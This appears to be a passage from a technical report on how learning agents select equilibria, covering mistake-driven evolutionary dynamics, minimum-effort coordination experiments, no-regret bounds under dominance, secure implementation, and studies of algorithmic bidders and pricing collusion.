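In all of these models, a population that settles at one equilibrium never leaves it. In the early 1990s economists asked what would happen if agents occasionally made mistakes or experimented. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but random changes, or mutations, never stop. These mutations eventually push the population out of any equilibrium, so the question becomes how much of its time it spends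 at each one.

Suppose 100 workers are offered a bonus of 2.5, and each gives the best reply to what the others did in the previous round. If everyone is working, about 40 must shirk by mistake in the same round before shirking becomes the best reply for the rest, while a switch from shirking to working requires about 60 simultaneous mistakes. If each mistake has a small probability *ε*, the switch to shirking has a probability of roughly *ε*⁴⁰ and the switch to working roughly *ε*⁶⁰. As *ε* shrinks, switches to working become much rarer than switches to shirking, so the population spends nearly all its time shirking.

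Economists call a state stochastically stable if the share of time that the population spends in it stays above zero as mistakes become arbitrarily rare. Finding the stable one of two equilibria means comparing how hard each is to leave, and *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) sets out this comparison in general form. When all mistakes are equally likely, the difficulty is measured by the number of mistakes needed to leave. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction and takes more mistakes to leave, so it is the stable one. At a bonus of 2.5, the workers then get 0.63 each when they could get 1.50.

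Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a model that also applies to a single pair of agents. As Shalizi describes it in a review of Young's book, agents remember the last *m* rounds, draw a random sample of *s* of them, and play the best reply to the behaviour in the sample, apart from occasional errors. Suppose two workers sample ten rounds each. At a bonus of 3, joint shirking can end after one of them works by mistake four times, because the partner may happen to sample all four. Ending joint work takes seven mistakes. At a bonus of 2.4, ending joint shirking takes seven mistakes and ending joint work takes four, so joint shirking is the stable equilibrium.

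Mistakes may take a very long time to move workers to the stochastically stable equilibrium. If each of the 100 workers makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that 40 of them err in the same round is about 1 in 10⁵². In practice, a population of that size would stay at whichever equilibrium it reached first. With the sample of ten, the chance of four mistakes in four given rounds is 1 in 100 million. A simulation could run for enough rounds to produce them, but a workplace could not. For most purposes, the starting point therefore matters more than stochastic stability, unless groups are small or mistakes are frequent.

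### Why the source of the mistakes matters

In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) question the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state. If mutations represent experiments, agents should experiment less when they are doing well.

Bergin and Lipman's example is a game with two equilibria, one paying each player 8 and the other 6. In a large population, about 40% of players must make mistakes to leave the better equilibrium, and about 60% to leave the worse one, the same shares as for the workers at a bonus of 2.5. With equal mistake rates, the worse equilibrium is stable. Bergin and Lipman then let the rate be *ε* in the worse equilibrium's basin and *ε*^*α* in the better one's. The better equilibrium becomes stable if *α* is above 60/40, or 1.5. For instance, if agents experiment in 1% of rounds when most of them shirk, they must experiment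 in less than 0.1% of rounds when most of them work for the better equilibrium to be stable.

Their general theorem shows that, for any long-run pattern the learning process could settle into without mistakes, some set of small mistake rates will lead the population arbitrarily close to it. Adding mistakes therefore narrows the prediction only if the modeller also restricts how the rates vary from one state to another. The stable equilibrium changes when some mistake rates shrink to zero faster than others, but not when the rates differ only by a fixed factor, such as ten.

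Other learning rules select other equilibria. In log-linear learning, agents usually choose the action that earns more reward, and a mistake becomes less likely the more reward it loses. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) lists it among several rules with known results. In games that have a potential (a function that changes by the same amount as the reward of any agent who switches action), this rule selects the outcome with the highest potential.

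The two-worker game has such a potential function. If its value is set to 0 when both agents shirk, it is *b*/4 − 1 when one works and 3*b*/4 − 2 when both do. Joint work therefore has the highest potential only when *b* is above 8/3, the same threshold at which working becomes risk-dominant. Wang and Wu also cite learning rules based on experimentation that select the equilibrium with the highest total reward, and others that maximise total reward even where the result is not an equilibrium. A designer who controls the agents' learning rules as well as their payments can choose a rule according to the outcome it leads to.

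### Exploration that falls as rewards rise

Wang and Wu's own model formalizes the idea that satisfied agents experiment less. Its agents play in long blocks, called epochs, and keep their behaviour fixed within each one. Each agent holds a belief about how the others act and plays a smoothed best reply to it, mostly taking the best action but sometimes taking others. At the end of an epoch, an agent may test its belief against what it has observed.

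If the belief fails the test, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but with probability *ξ*^*f*(*V*) it explores by drawing a new one anyway. Here *V* is the long-run reward the agent expects, *f* is a positive, increasing function, and *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the general level of exploration. Because *ξ* is below 1, a higher expected reward makes exploration less likely.

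In this model, a stochastically stable state is a combination of beliefs and behaviour whose share of the epochs does not fall to zero as *ξ* approaches zero. Wang and Wu prove that the stable states are exactly those where all beliefs are approximately correct and the lowest *f*(*V*) among the agents is as high as possible. If all agents have the same *f*, learning therefore selects approximate Nash equilibria that maximise the reward of the worst-off agent.

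For the workers at a bonus of 2.5, this reverses the earlier prediction. Each gets 1.50 from joint work and 0.63 from joint shirking, so joint work is stable even though shirking is risk-dominant. If *ξ* is 0.01 and *f*(*V*) is the reward per round, an agent whose belief has passed the test explores about 0.1% of the time under joint work and about 5.6% under joint shirking.

The size of the basins of attraction no longer matters because a single exploration by one agent can end any equilibrium. That agent may draw any belief, including one that makes it act in a way that contradicts the other agents' beliefs. The others then reject their beliefs, and all the agents search until they find another consistent combination. The agent with the least to lose is the most likely to start this process.

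The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- Rewards and the environment respond smoothly to changes in the other agents' behaviour.
- The smoothing and the tolerance for wrong beliefs are small, and the grid of possible beliefs is fine enough.
- Agents can reach every state of the environment from every other.
- Their observations allow them to distinguish between different ways the others might be acting.
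- Each agent always has some possible belief that would upset everyone's expectations at once.
- The tests make errors far less often than agents explore.

The last of these is demanding. In the example with *ξ* at 0.01, at most about one test in 100 million may give the wrong answer, so the epochs must be long enough to allow that accuracy. The agents must also know how their own rewards depend on everyone's actions, although they need not know the others' rewards. The theorem does not apply to a much simpler agent that only repeats actions that have brought it high rewards.

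The equilibrium that is best for the worst-off agent may not be the one the designer wants. In Glover's example of comparative pay with a bonus of 10, each manager earned 0 when both worked and 1 when both shirked, so Wang and Wu's rule would favour shirking. Giving agents different functions *f* changes which agents the selection favours, because an agent with lower transformed values explores more and so upsets equilibria that are bad for it.

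Wang and Wu apply the result to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce in a market where the price falls as total output rises. Each firm sees a noisy public signal of the quantities and can respond to the last *L* signals. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, then with suitable learning settings every stochastically stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. A longer memory never lowers the minimum profit that the firms expect, and may raise it. The firms reach these profits without being instructed to collude, because they leave low-profit equilibria more often than high-profit ones.

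### What people do in minimum-effort games

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran laboratory experiments on how people behave in games with the same structure, using groups whose results depended on the member who worked least (*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*). Crawford (1991) describes the design and results in detail in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*.

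The subjects were undergraduates in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's minimum effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own.

| | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject chooses 7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **Subject chooses 4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
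| **Subject chooses 1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and each of these seven equilibria is strict. All the subjects would be best off if everyone chose 7. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, which gives priority to payoff dominance, therefore predicts an effort of 7.

The groups' first-round choices varied widely. The experimenters announced the minimum after each round, and efforts fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the subjects had reached the lowest effort, which was the most common choice in every group.

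Misunderstanding does not explain the decline. When the experimenters made effort free, so that the highest effort, 7, became weakly dominant, 84% of the subjects chose it immediately and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. But when the cost returned, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds, despite their recent success at the highest.

The tipping point explains why group size matters so much. Suppose people choose only between 1 and 7. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if everyone else does and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70, so 7 pays more on average only if the chance that everyone else chooses it is above one half. A single partner must therefore choose 7 more than half the time, while each of 14 others, choosing independently, must do so more than 95% of the time. Crawford makes a similar point with a simplified stag hunt. The good equilibrium survives small disturbances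 when people play in random pairs, but one person choosing low effort is enough to upset it when a large population all plays together.

The cost of effort has a comparable effect. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games* (2016) notes that neither this cost nor the number of players changes the set of Nash equilibria in minimum-effort games, yet behaviour in experiments departs from what game theory predicts. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players chose efforts between 110 and 170, and each received the lower of the two efforts minus a cost per unit of their own. When a unit of effort cost 0.1, players coordinated well at 170. When it cost 0.9, they chose 110 about half the time. If 110 and 170 were the only choices, the tipping point would equal the cost, so a player would gain from choosing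 170 only if the partner were more than 10% likely to choose it in the first case and more than 90% likely in the second.

Groups do not always converge on the lowest effort. In a companion experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, each member of a nine-person group received more when the group's median effort was higher and less when their own effort was far from it. One careless person cannot move a median much. With three minor exceptions, these groups converged within five to ten rounds on the first round's median, so the starting point determined the result, as in the replicator model.

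Van Huyck and colleagues also put subjects from the large groups into pairs, with the original payments. When the pairs stayed together, 90% of the subjects reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the partners changed every round, efforts drifted without a clear trend. One would expect this drift because the tipping point for a pair with these payments is exactly one half, so neither high nor low effort is risk-dominant.

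Fixed pairs had another advantage. Someone who will meet the same partner again can choose a high effort now to encourage the partner to do so later. Crawford thinks this reasoning mattered only in the fixed pairs, and that elsewhere the subjects used past rounds mainly to predict what the others would do. Agents that adjust to past rewards without considering their influence on others are more like the subjects with changing partners, so they may not succeed as the fixed pairs did.

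Large groups can also reach high effort if they start small. Experimenters have begun with a few people who coordinated well and then gradually added newcomers. This worked only when the newcomers had seen the group's history.

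## What a dominant strategy adds, in theory and in auctions

In the last section, the starting point often decided the outcome because each agent's best action depended on what the others were doing. A strictly dominant action removes that dependence, and for a very wide class of learning rules we can bound how often an agent fails to take it.

### How often a learner can miss a dominant action

An agent's regret after *T* rounds is the extra reward it would have earned by taking the best single action in every round, if the other agents had still done exactly what they did. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, write it as

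*R*(*T*) = max*ₐ* Σ*ₜ* [*u*(*a*, *oₜ*) − *u*(*aₜ*, *oₜ*)],

where *aₜ* is the agent's action in round *t*, *oₜ* is what the others did, and *u* is the resulting reward. For a no-regret learner, *R*(*T*)/*T* falls to zero as *T* grows. The best-known example is multiplicative weights. The agent keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well in the last round, and chooses actions at random in proportion to their weights. Rules of this kind keep regret to roughly the square root of *T*, whatever the others do. There are also versions for agents that see only the reward of the action they took.

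Now suppose that one action always pays at least *d* more than every alternative. Each time the agent does something else, it falls at least *d* further behind an agent that always takes the dominant action. If it does so in *N* of the *T* rounds, it ends up at least *dN* behind. Its regret is therefore at least *dN*, which gives

*N*/*T* ≤ *R*(*T*)/(*dT*).

With a bonus of 4.4 in the two-worker example, working beats shirking by 0.1 if the partner shirks and by 1.2 if the partner works. The margin *d* is the smaller figure, 0.1. An agent whose regret equals the square root of *T* has a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, so it has shirked in at most 1,000 of them, or 10%.

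| Bonus | Margin *d* | Most shirking in 10,000 rounds | Most shirking in 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.04 | 0.01 | 100% | 10% |
| 4.4 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% |

The argument holds for any partner, including one that is also learning, acts at random or tries to cause trouble. Its limit on shirking is also a worst case. If the partner always works, each round of shirking reduces the agent's reward by 1.2, so the same agent can have shirked in at most 83 of the 10,000 rounds.

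In the first row of the table, a bonus of 4.04 makes working strictly dominant, which is enough in theory, but the bound still allows an agent to shirk in all of the first 10,000 rounds. A designer who wants results within a reasonable time has to pay a bonus some margin above the minimum needed for dominance.

At a bonus of 3 there is no such bound. If both agents shirk in every round, each earns 0.75, while working throughout would have earned 0.5. Their regret is therefore zero, so they can shirk forever and still meet the no-regret standard.

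### Dominance in several rounds

Some schemes give only one agent a dominant action, and the other agent's best action becomes clear once the first consistently plays it. Suppose the firm pays the first worker 4.4 and the second 2.4. By working, the second worker gains 0.2 if the first works but loses 0.4 if the first shirks. Iterated dominance removes shirking for the first worker and then for the second.

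The second worker's shirking is also bounded, but less tightly. Let *R* be the larger of the two workers' regrets. The first worker shirks in at most 10*R* rounds. If the second shirks in *N* rounds, always working would have earned it at least 0.2*N* − 0.6 × 10*R* more, because the first worker also shirked in at most 10*R* of those rounds. This gain cannot exceed *R*, so *N* is at most 35*R*. If *R* is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the second worker can shirk up to 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the first. A scheme that needs many steps of elimination may therefore take a very long time to work in practice, even if it works in theory.

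Paul Milgrom and John Roberts established more general results in two papers from 1990 and 1991. They considered agents that eventually abandon an action if another would have done better against everything the other agents have recently done. Such agents end up using only actions that survive iterated dominance. If only one combination of actions survives, they reach it from any starting point. In games with complementary efforts, they end up somewhere between the lowest and highest equilibria, but for two workers with a bonus of 3, that range includes every combination of actions.

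No-regret learners need not behave this way. When every agent's regret vanishes, their joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. A game solvable by iterated dominance has only one such equilibrium if each agent has two actions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) states this without the two-action condition, but the three-action game in the table is a counterexample. The table gives an agent's reward and is the same for both agents.

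| | Other plays high | Other plays middle | Other plays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays high** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Plays middle** | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| **Plays low** | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Middle earns more than high whatever the other agent plays. Once high is ruled out, low always earns more than middle, so "both low" is the only Nash equilibrium. But suppose the agents both play high in 40% of rounds and both play low in the other 60%. Each averages 5.2. Against the same play by the other agent, always playing high would have earned 4, always middle 5, and always low 2.4. Neither agent has any regret, even though middle would have earned more in every round where it played high.

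This does not contradict the earlier bound, which requires a single action that beats all the others. Middle beats high but loses to low.

Many common algorithms would not stay in this pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan's auction paper discusses "mean-based" learners, such as multiplicative weights, which rarely choose an action once its total past reward is well below another's. High's total falls at least 1 further behind middle's in every round, so a mean-based learner soon drops high, and middle then falls behind low in the same way. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based agents' play converges, neither still uses an action that is weakly dominated against the actions the other still uses.

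### Why a unique Nash equilibrium is not enough

A designer who tries to avoid the drawbacks of requiring a dominant strategy by making the desired equilibrium the only one faces the difficulty in the last example. The same difficulty arises in a first-price auction. Two bidders each value an item at 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In every Nash equilibrium the price is close to 1.

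Kolumbus and Nisan give a coarse correlated equilibrium with a much lower price. In each auction, both bidders make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often, and a random draw breaks the tie. Each bidder earns about 0.271 on average. A bidder who always bid just above 0.46 would win half the auctions at a profit of 0.54, for an average of 0.27. Always bidding just above 0.64 or 0.73 would also earn 0.27. No fixed bid earns more than following the pattern, and the seller receives 0.46 on average instead of about 1.

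For any coarse correlated equilibrium of the auction, some no-regret algorithms reach it. Each agent follows a fixed schedule of bids for as long as the other agent does, and switches to a standard no-regret rule if the other stops. These equilibria can differ in revenue, so the seller cannot predict what the auction will earn just from knowing that the agents have no regret.

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove that a large class of learning rules, which they call uncoupled, cannot always find the Nash equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, how an agent adjusts depends on its own payoffs and on everyone's current strategies, but not on the other agents' payoffs. Nearly every rule in this report so far is uncoupled.

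Their proof uses a game with three players in a ring, each of whom has two actions and wants to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks each action half the time. Suppose some uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium.

1. Change the third player's payoffs slightly. The only effect on the equilibrium is to move the first player's probability from a half to some nearby value *y*.
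2. The rule must be at rest in the new equilibrium, so the first player does not adjust when playing *y* against two players who each play a half.
3. The first player's own payoffs have not changed. Under an uncoupled rule, that player must behave the same way in the original game, and so does not correct a drift from a half to *y*.
4. The same is true of the other two players.

Small disturbances die out only if the players' corrections of their own drift add up to a negative number. Here they add up to zero, so the equilibrium is not stable and the rule does not lead to it.

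By the theorem, no uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game of a family that includes all games sufficiently close to this one. The theorem covers deterministic, continuous-time rules that respond smoothly to the current strategies and have no other memory. It also requires the equilibrium to be stable in a slightly strong sense, in which small disturbances shrink exponentially.

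In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction to uncoupled rules, so agents may know everything about one another's payoffs. A rule can run in continuous or discrete time, but it must be deterministic and continuous, and it must leave play unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. They call a rule Nash-convergent if some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium always falls while play is outside equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that some games have no Nash-convergent rule.

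The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. If the whole strategy space flowed towards the loop in the required way, a thin ring around the loop would have to share a topological property with the whole space. This is impossible because the ring has a hole and the strategy space does not.

Such a game is degenerate, meaning that almost any small change to its payoffs would break up the loop. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that does converge, which is to find an equilibrium and then move straight towards it. But there is no known efficient method for finding an equilibrium, and a rule that must find one before it starts hardly counts as learning. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable: if every game had a convergent rule that was easy to compute at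 each step, then P would equal PPAD, and finding a Nash equilibrium would be computationally easy.

Milionis and colleagues also extend their impossibility result to approximate equilibria. If the learning rule must stay at approximate equilibria too, the result still holds for some games after small changes to their payoffs.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one in any game that has such an equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) finds that, with many players, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have one. These methods work by searching, which can take a long time.

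A designer only needs a learning rule that works in the game the designer has chosen. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can be guaranteed to reach equilibrium in some special families of games, including games solvable by iterated dominance and two-player games with a potential. The two-worker project has a potential at any bonus, so at a bonus of 3 the workers will very likely settle down, but they may settle on shirking.

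### Weak dominance and the second-price auction

The regret bound divides by the margin *d*, so it gives no guarantee when *d* is zero. This happens when an action is only weakly dominant, as working is at a bonus of exactly 4.

Many well-known mechanisms have a weakly dominant strategy. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding its true value is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better.

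The auction has many other equilibria. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1 and 0.5. If the first bids 0 and the second bids 1.2, the second wins and pays nothing. The first could win only by paying 1.2 for something worth 1. Neither gains by changing their bid, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. In another equilibrium the first bids 1 and the second bids 0.1, so the bidder who values the item more wins, but the seller receives 0.1 instead of 0.5.

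Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a stricter standard. A mechanism securely implements a goal if, for all possible preferences, an equilibrium in dominant strategies exists and every Nash equilibrium gives the desired outcome. They prove that a goal can be securely implemented only if honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism and the goal has what they call the rectangular property.

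Suppose two agents can each make a false report and, when the other lies, each does exactly as well by lying as by telling the truth. The property requires the two lies to produce the same outcome as the two truths. If honesty is dominant, telling the truth is a best reply to the other's lie. A lie that does equally well is also a best reply, so the pair of lies is a Nash equilibrium, and secure implementation requires its outcome to be right.

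The second-price auction fails this test. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 1 but reports 0, and the second values it at 0.5 but reports 1.2. Neither bidder's outcome would change if it alone switched to the truth, because the first would still lose and the second would still win and pay nothing. But if both switched, the first bidder would get the item.

Saijo and colleagues prove that if some mechanism achieves secure implementation, a direct mechanism does too. Unlike the usual revelation principle, this version does not reintroduce bad equilibria.

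But this standard is hard to meet. For a yes-or-no decision about a public project, no secure mechanism always maximises the total benefit. In a common model of voting without payments, any secure rule that chooses a single outcome either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes chooses an outcome that everyone likes less than some other outcome.

It is easier when the decision is a matter of degree. Suppose that two people must choose the level of a public service, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and their ideal. Each reports an ideal level, the mechanism chooses the midpoint, and each person pays the square of the distance between the midpoint and the *other* person's report. With a true ideal of *t* and reports *r*₁ and *r*₂, the first person's total loss works out as

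½(*r*₁ − *t*)² + ½(*r*₂ − *t*)².

The first person controls only the first term, which is smallest when *r*₁ = *t*. A lie of size *k* lowers their payoff by *k*²/2, whatever the other person says. A learner would therefore get a clear signal against large lies and a weaker one against small ones.

### What people did with each kind of mechanism

Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato compared a secure mechanism with an insecure one in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006). Saijo and Yamato (2007) describe the design and results in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"). The insecure mechanism was the pivotal mechanism, a relative of the second-price auction. Two people report what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is zero or more. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays for the loss this causes the other. In the experiment, the project was worth −6 to one person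 and 8 to the other, so it should have gone ahead. The secure mechanism was the one with the midpoint, and the true ideals were 12 and 17.

The experimenters ran each mechanism once in Tokyo and once at Purdue University, with 20 subjects per session. Subjects met a new partner each round and saw only a table of payoffs, with no explanation of the mechanism. This design was meant to give the pivotal mechanism its best chance. In an earlier experiment by Kawagoe and Mori, fewer than 20% of subjects told the truth when they knew only the rules, but nearly half did when they also had a payoff table.

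| | Pivotal mechanism | Secure mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs of choices | 625 | 625 |
| Nash equilibria | 327 | 1 |
| Equilibria with the wrong outcome | 165 | 0 |
| Pairs in which both used a dominant strategy | 90 of 180 (50%) | 146 of 180 (81%) |

The bad equilibria did little direct harm, because only one of the 180 pairs in the pivotal mechanism reached one. Another 60 pairs reached equilibria in which at least one person was not using a dominant strategy but the project still went ahead. The remaining 29 were not in equilibrium, and none of them carried out the project.

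A more likely explanation for the gap is that many lies in the pivotal mechanism didn't reduce the liar's payoff. Once one person's choice was fixed, the other's 25 options gave at most two different payoffs, so most mistakes went uncorrected. In the secure mechanism, every choice more than one step from the truth was strictly dominated. Honesty still prevailed there, although it was only weakly dominant because the experimenters had rounded the payoffs and levels to whole numbers.

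The mechanisms also differed in other ways. In the pivotal mechanism, two people could jointly earn 476 in one of the bad equilibria but only 420 by telling the truth, because truth-telling made one of them pay a tax. The experiment shows that dominance alone was not enough to make people tell the truth, but it does not show how much of the difference in results came from the number of equilibria.

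### Why studies of learning bidders disagree

Two studies of software bidders seem to contradict each other. In one, the second-price auction works perfectly and the first-price auction fails, while in the other, the first-price auction works and the second-price auction loses nearly half its revenue.

| | Banchio and Skrzypacz | Kolumbus and Nisan |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning rule** | Q-learning | Multiplicative weights |
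| **What a bidder learns each round** | What its own bid earned | What every possible bid would have earned |
| **Bidders' values** | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 |
| **Second-price auction: average price** | 0.95 (theory: 0.95) | 0.27 (theory: 0.50) |
| **First-price auction: average price** | 0.24 (theory: 0.95) | About 0.50 (theory: 0.50) |

The first study is by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. Their bidders use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*b*) of the long-run value of each bid *b*. After bidding *b* and earning *r*, a bidder updates that one estimate:

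new *Q*(*b*) = (1 − *α*)*Q*(*b*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* × (highest current *Q*)].

The learning rate *α* was 0.05, and *γ*, the weight on future rewards, was 0.99. Bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Bidders mostly chose the bid with the highest estimated value and sometimes explored at random. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run.

With this grid, both auctions, played once, have the same single Nash equilibrium, in which both bidders bid 0.95 and each would do strictly worse with any other bid. The bidders always reached this equilibrium in the second-price auction, but in the first-price auction they settled on much lower bids that varied between runs. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept exploration going for 100 million rounds, the first-price bidders cycled among low bids and never settled.

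A further experiment counts against the idea that bidders in the second-price auction always reached 0.95 because it has a dominant strategy. The winner now paid a mixture of the two bids. Putting any weight on the winner's own bid removes the dominant strategy, but the bidders still always reached 0.95 when that weight was small. They failed more often as the weight increased.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what a winner learns. A winner in a second-price auction pays the other bid and gains nothing by bidding less, whereas a winner in a first-price auction gains by bidding only just above its rival, which pulls bids down. Suppose both bidders bid 0.3 and one moves to 0.4. The other starts to lose, explores, and eventually also bids 0.4. Both again win half the time, but they pay more. Neither has tried 0.3 recently, so they still have their old, favourable estimates of it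 and gradually return to it.

Better feedback breaks this cycle. If bidders find out the lowest bid that would have won, they can update their estimates for all bids after every auction. They then see that 0.3 would have lost to 0.4, and bids rise close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

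The bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan had full feedback from the start, and their first-price auction did work. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if play between mean-based learners converges, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays close to the lower value. Their second-price auction fails because of the flat payoffs described above. The bidder with a value of 1 soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. From then on, the bidder with a value of 0.5 loses whatever it bids, so every bid earns zero and its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5, only slightly favouring the higher bids that won a few early auctions. The winner pays those random bids, about 0.27 on average.

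More feedback would not help this bidder, because it already receives the payoff that every possible bid would have earned, and each is zero. Banchio and Skrzypacz avoid the problem by giving both bidders the same value. A losing bidder can then always gain by matching the winner, even at a bid of 0.95. Kolumbus and Nisan cite earlier work with a different remedy, a long first phase in which all agents bid at random. Every bid then has some chance of winning, so bidding honestly is strictly better while the agents are forming their estimates, and they learn their dominant strategies.

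Neither study ranks the two auction formats in general. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the low first-price bids depend on how the Q-learners begin. Banchio and Skrzypacz started every estimate at 100, the value of winning for free forever, which forces bidders to try every bid. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) varied many features at once and found that, for simple Q-learners, the auction format hardly mattered, while the number of bidders mattered most. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used contextual bandits, which consider extra information before each bid. First-price auctions earned more when bidders used pacing algorithms, which adjust bids to spread a budget over time. To choose a format on these grounds, a seller would need to know which software the bidders use.

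### Users who mislead their own agents

A user can gain by lying to their own bidding agent, even in a second-price auction, which is known for making honesty safe. Suppose a user values an item at 0.4 and faces a rival with a value of 0.5 in Kolumbus and Nisan's auction. If the user reports 0.4 to the agent, it loses almost every time and the user earns nothing. If the user reports 1, the agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 per auction.

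Even strict dominance does not always prevent this. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example in which one user chooses between a top and a bottom row and the other between left and right. The first user's rewards are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2 | 4 |

For the first user, bottom is better than top by 1 in both columns. The second user prefers left against bottom and right against top. If both users tell their agents the true rewards, the agents learn to play bottom and left, and the first user gets 2. If the first user instead tells its agent that top-left is worth 5 rather than 1, then in the long run its agent plays top half the time and the second user's agent plays right three quarters of the time. The first user's average reward, calculated from the true values, rises to 3.

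The user gains by influencing the other agent, which the user's own agent never tries to do. In effect, the user commits to playing top more often, and the other agent learns to respond. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if the user's agent accepts a wide enough range of reports, a user with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever such a commitment would improve the user's outcome.

The lie gains nothing if the other agent also has a strictly dominant action, because that agent will learn to take it regardless. Schipper (2015) finds a similar limit in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*. A player who knows that the opponent uses an uncoupled learning rule that leads to Nash equilibrium generally wouldn't choose to adopt one too, because the player can do better by teaching the opponent to respond to a commitment. The main exception is games in which one round of removing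 weakly dominated actions leaves a single outcome. The project is such a game when the bonus is 4.4 for both workers.

### Pricing algorithms and the meaning of collusion

Pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high. In the best-known simulation, from 2020, Calvano and colleagues had Q-learners set prices in a market with a few sellers. Banchio and Skrzypacz say that these algorithms track past prices and adopt the strategies of an implicit cartel. In such a cartel, undercutting the other sellers is unprofitable because it provokes a period of low prices.

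Economists disagree about how often high prices have this cause. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders reached profitable low bids with no memory of past auctions, so they could not have been carrying out threats. Either bidder could have earned more by raising its bid slightly while the other kept to its usual bid, but as soon as it learned to do so, the other adjusted too. Banchio and Skrzypacz also cite Hansen and colleagues, whose pricing algorithms reached collusive prices because their model of the market was misspecified, and Asker and colleagues, who found less collusion among algorithms that update their estimates for all prices at once.

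Better feedback or better algorithms should lower high prices that come from poor learning, but if the prices rest on threats that the sellers have learned to expect, better learning could make them harder to bring down. Wang and Wu's 2026 result, described in the last section, is the second kind, because their firms reach approximate equilibria of the repeated game.

The two ideas of good learning lead to different outcomes in the earlier example of two managers who are paid for succeeding alone and gain by taking turns to work. At a bonus of 8.8, working is strictly dominant by 0.1, so a manager whose turn it is to shirk would have earned 0.1 more by working in that round, given what the colleague did. Each manager shirks in half the rounds, so average regret stays at 0.05 per round however long they play. A no-regret learner must therefore give up the arrangement, even though both managers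 then earn less, while an agent that can predict its colleague's response will keep it going. The bound at the start of this section therefore protects a designer only from collusion among no-regret learners.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose at petrol retailers that adopted automated pricing. Higher margins are consistent both with learned threats and with algorithms failing to find the profitable price cut.

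## Paying agents for reports that agree

The three engineers who reported on a machine's safety could all give the same empty answer because nobody checked their reports against the machine. Many organisations have the same problem as the engineers' employer. A website can't verify a restaurant review, and the staff of an online course can't regrade thousands of essays. They can instead pay people according to how their reports compare with those of others who saw the same thing. These payments can make honesty an equilibrium, but they can also reward people for all giving the same answer without looking.

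### Scoring a report against a peer's

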